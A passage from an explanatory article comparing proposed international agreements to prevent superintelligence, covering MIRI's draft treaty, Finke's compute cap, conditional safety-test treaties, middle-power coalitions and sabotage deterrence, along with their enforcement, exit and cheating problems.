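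MIRI also listed ways in which countries outside the agreement could weaken it without building superintelligence. Monitoring them would be expensive, especially while the coalition was small. Researchers could move to these countries, and members could secretly do forbidden work there. Companies that ignored the rules could undercut those that followed them, giving the compliant companies a reason to lobby against membership.

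The argument is strongest for countries that have few chips and cannot make their own. It is much weaker for China, which is trying to replicate each step of the supply chain. If China joined and later left with working chip factories, the remaining members could no longer cut off its chip supply.

Controlling chips also achieves less as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, three years from now, 16 chips could do what 432 can do today (16 × 3³). The coalition would therefore have to stop research as well as control chips.

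### A temporary cap that relies on reputation

Finke makes more pessimistic assumptions about enforcement. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign, but that some other states might still catch up and that no member can switch off another's chips. A member that broke the agreement would then risk little except its reputation. Reputation matters most to states that expect to keep gaining from trade, and Finke is unsure that trade between states with and without advanced AI would keep benefiting both.

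Finke's agreement would set a five-year cap on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover preparations for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

The fixed term makes joining less risky for a government that might change its mind. But Finke notes that developers who expected the cap to end could use the time to prepare for a rapid expansion. AI would also keep improving under the cap. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run after five years would achieve as much as one that used 243 times the computing at the start.

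A member could leave earlier on four months' notice, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based this period on how fast an outsider could build a data centre. In his scenario, a state that is far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a facility to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre, the largest type, was 12 months, but Finke chose four months because developers had already completed one facility for frontier AI in about that time.

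If a member detected the construction on the first day and gave notice immediately, it would be free of the cap just as the outsider's data centre opened. If it detected the construction after two months, the outsider would have a two-month head start. With twelve months' notice, the head start would be ten months. Finke's figure holds only if construction does not get faster and members cannot predict or prevent the outsider's expansion.

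Finke's short notice period protects a member that needs to respond to an outsider, while MIRI's long one protects the remaining members from the state that leaves.

Finke also thinks that an outsider catching up could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which would let members leave even if the treaty had no exit clause. This seems doubtful, because negotiators would foresee that an outsider might catch up, just as they would foresee a breakthrough.

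### Permission that depends on safety tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers could continue unless the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, in which case the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. Earlier proposals set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, but Scholefield and colleagues left the choice to the institutes.

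They thought the treaty would need both the United States and China, and that trade and shared benefits were the most promising ways to attract members. Their list of provisions has no exit clause, so under the Vienna Convention a member might have no right to leave without the others' consent.

A conditional treaty may be easier to accept than a ban because states give up nothing until a model fails a safety test. But the tests may miss a danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Safety Institute that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

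### Pressing the superpowers

Other proposals would pressure one or both of the leading AI powers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* describes an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If an outside state crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond with penalties, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

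The plan is for the coalition to grow until one superpower sees an advantage in joining, which would leave the other isolated. If this worked, it would be the first AI agreement that other states had pressed a major AI power to accept. The authors concede that it might fail if the coalition formed too late, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. In terms of the earlier theoretical example, the prize for cheating would have grown faster than the penalty.

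In September 2026, Miotti, who runs the pro-ban campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* for a coalition led by the United States and its allies. The coalition would prohibit superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries, and use deterrence and Western control of chips to stop anyone else from building it. China would face pressure if it declined to join, whereas under MIRI's draft it would be a founder. On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to promote an international ban.

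### Sabotage instead of a treaty

States might also restrain each other without any agreement by threatening sabotage, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought such threats would probably not work for long. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They compared it to nuclear deterrence and denied that they were advocating attacks.

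Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argued that such threats keep the peace only if states can see and disrupt what their rivals are building. Security must be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival government to break in. They thought rivals could probably see and disrupt projects as long as frontier training required many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

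Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if decision-makers already know about the threat and believe it. A government that did not might keep developing AI until its rivals attacked. But they note that an unrestrained AI race could also lead to war, and that deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe.

Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high under mutual threats of sabotage and low under a coordinated halt. They also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, which permits many of the same attacks. The draft may still be safer, because it gives states a way to check their suspicions before acting on them. Threats of sabotage could also lead to a treaty if rivals accepted inspections in return for a promise not to attack, though every party would be joining under pressure.

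### When an outsider catches up

Under MIRI's draft, members would try to stop a country outside the agreement from gathering enough chips to train a frontier model. MIRI acknowledges that if members were unsure of succeeding, they might abandon the ban and start racing themselves. They could do this quickly because the draft lets them keep their chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues considered requiring members to destroy their chips instead, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the longer warning was not clearly worth the loss of today's AI services.

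Under Finke's agreement, members could leave lawfully, so the agreement might end without anyone breaking it. The risk is that a government already wanting to leave could exaggerate an outsider's progress and call it an extraordinary event.

The conditional treaty would let members keep developing AI, so an outsider would find it harder to overtake them. The treaty would come under strain when an institute found a dangerous model and ordered a pause while the outsider continued, because governments would have a strong reason to press their institutes to reverse the decision.

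States can threaten to sabotage newcomers as much as established rivals, and they don't have to wait for a notice period or a vote. But a newcomer with a small, efficient project might be hard to find.

### When the enforcer gives up or cheats

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be both the main enforcers and the members most able to cheat. Any member could request a surprise inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still monitor the other with its own intelligence services, and the treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. But neither could safely bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. If one began to cheat, the other would probably race. Although the treaty provides for force, it would have to be self-enforcing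 between these two.

If an enforcer lost interest, a cheater's chips would keep running under the shutdown switches, which someone has to use, but would stop under the licences, which have to be renewed. Licences therefore suit a treaty that has to survive an indifferent government, although a hostile government could threaten to withhold them in an unrelated dispute.

Smaller members would have little protection from the Council, which could amend the treaty by consensus while they could only make recommendations. The right to leave a treaty normally protects weak states from changes they oppose, but these members would have to give up their chips to leave.

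A powerful member could also misuse its right to attack. The draft forbids attacks aimed at seizing territory or changing a government, and it requires attackers to state publicly what would make them stop. But the Council would review an attack only afterwards. If the Council also decided these reviews by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

Finke's agreement doesn't depend on an enforcer that could leave, but little in it would deter a powerful member that no longer cares about its reputation. Under the conditional treaty, each government would police its own developers. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other members would have to trust the results. A new government could stay in the treaty and keep its institute but appoint staff who approve everything.

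Local governments can also cheat. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials might protect a successful AI company in the same way.

When states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, enforcement is up to the competitors themselves. They are unlikely to lose interest in it, because each is protecting itself. But a state could sabotage its rivals' projects and continue its own.

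### Whether a hard exit keeps states out

Governments may refuse to join a treaty if leaving it would mean surrendering their chips. Finke argues that they will want a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He also thinks they are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

Scher and colleagues reply that leaving has to be hard because one departure could lead others to race. They expect leaders who understand the danger to accept strict terms. Finke partly agrees, noting that fear of nuclear war persuaded states to accept inspections they might otherwise have considered intrusive.

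Exit terms may matter less to a small country than they seem to. If the coalition already existed, it would deny the country advanced chips and could attack any superintelligence project there, whether or not the country had ever joined. Gruber's reluctant states were in a similar position when they joined trade agreements. But the United States and China would face no such coalition until they formed one, so difficult exit terms are most likely to deter them from joining, and they are the two states the treaty needs most. Scher and colleagues would introduce the restrictions in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building, which might make the first step easier.

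### Whether force drives research into hiding

Force may also push AI research underground, as it did with German weapons after 1919. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier AI is hard to hide because it requires thousands of chips and rare skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel contract terms that stopped them from speaking.

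Secrecy would be a problem under a voluntary agreement too. Scher and colleagues argue that if states merely declared their chips, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

Small projects are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without being noticed. When they wrote, it was also unclear whether existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a secret project might need fewer people and therefore have fewer potential whistleblowers.

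### Whether treaties hurt the states that keep them

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They thought the United States would limit its own AI industry while China and other rivals caught up or moved ahead. They also thought checking compliance would require access to companies' models, data and code, which competing states would be very unlikely to allow.

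MIRI's draft is meant to avoid this problem by monitoring chips, which reveals less about the models that run on them. It would bind China as well as the United States. But inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to data centres, and a government might refuse that too.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and might expose sensitive information. They consider this worthwhile because they think the winner of the race would probably lose control of what it had built. McBride and Thierer doubt that AI poses such a danger, so better inspections alone would probably not change their minds.
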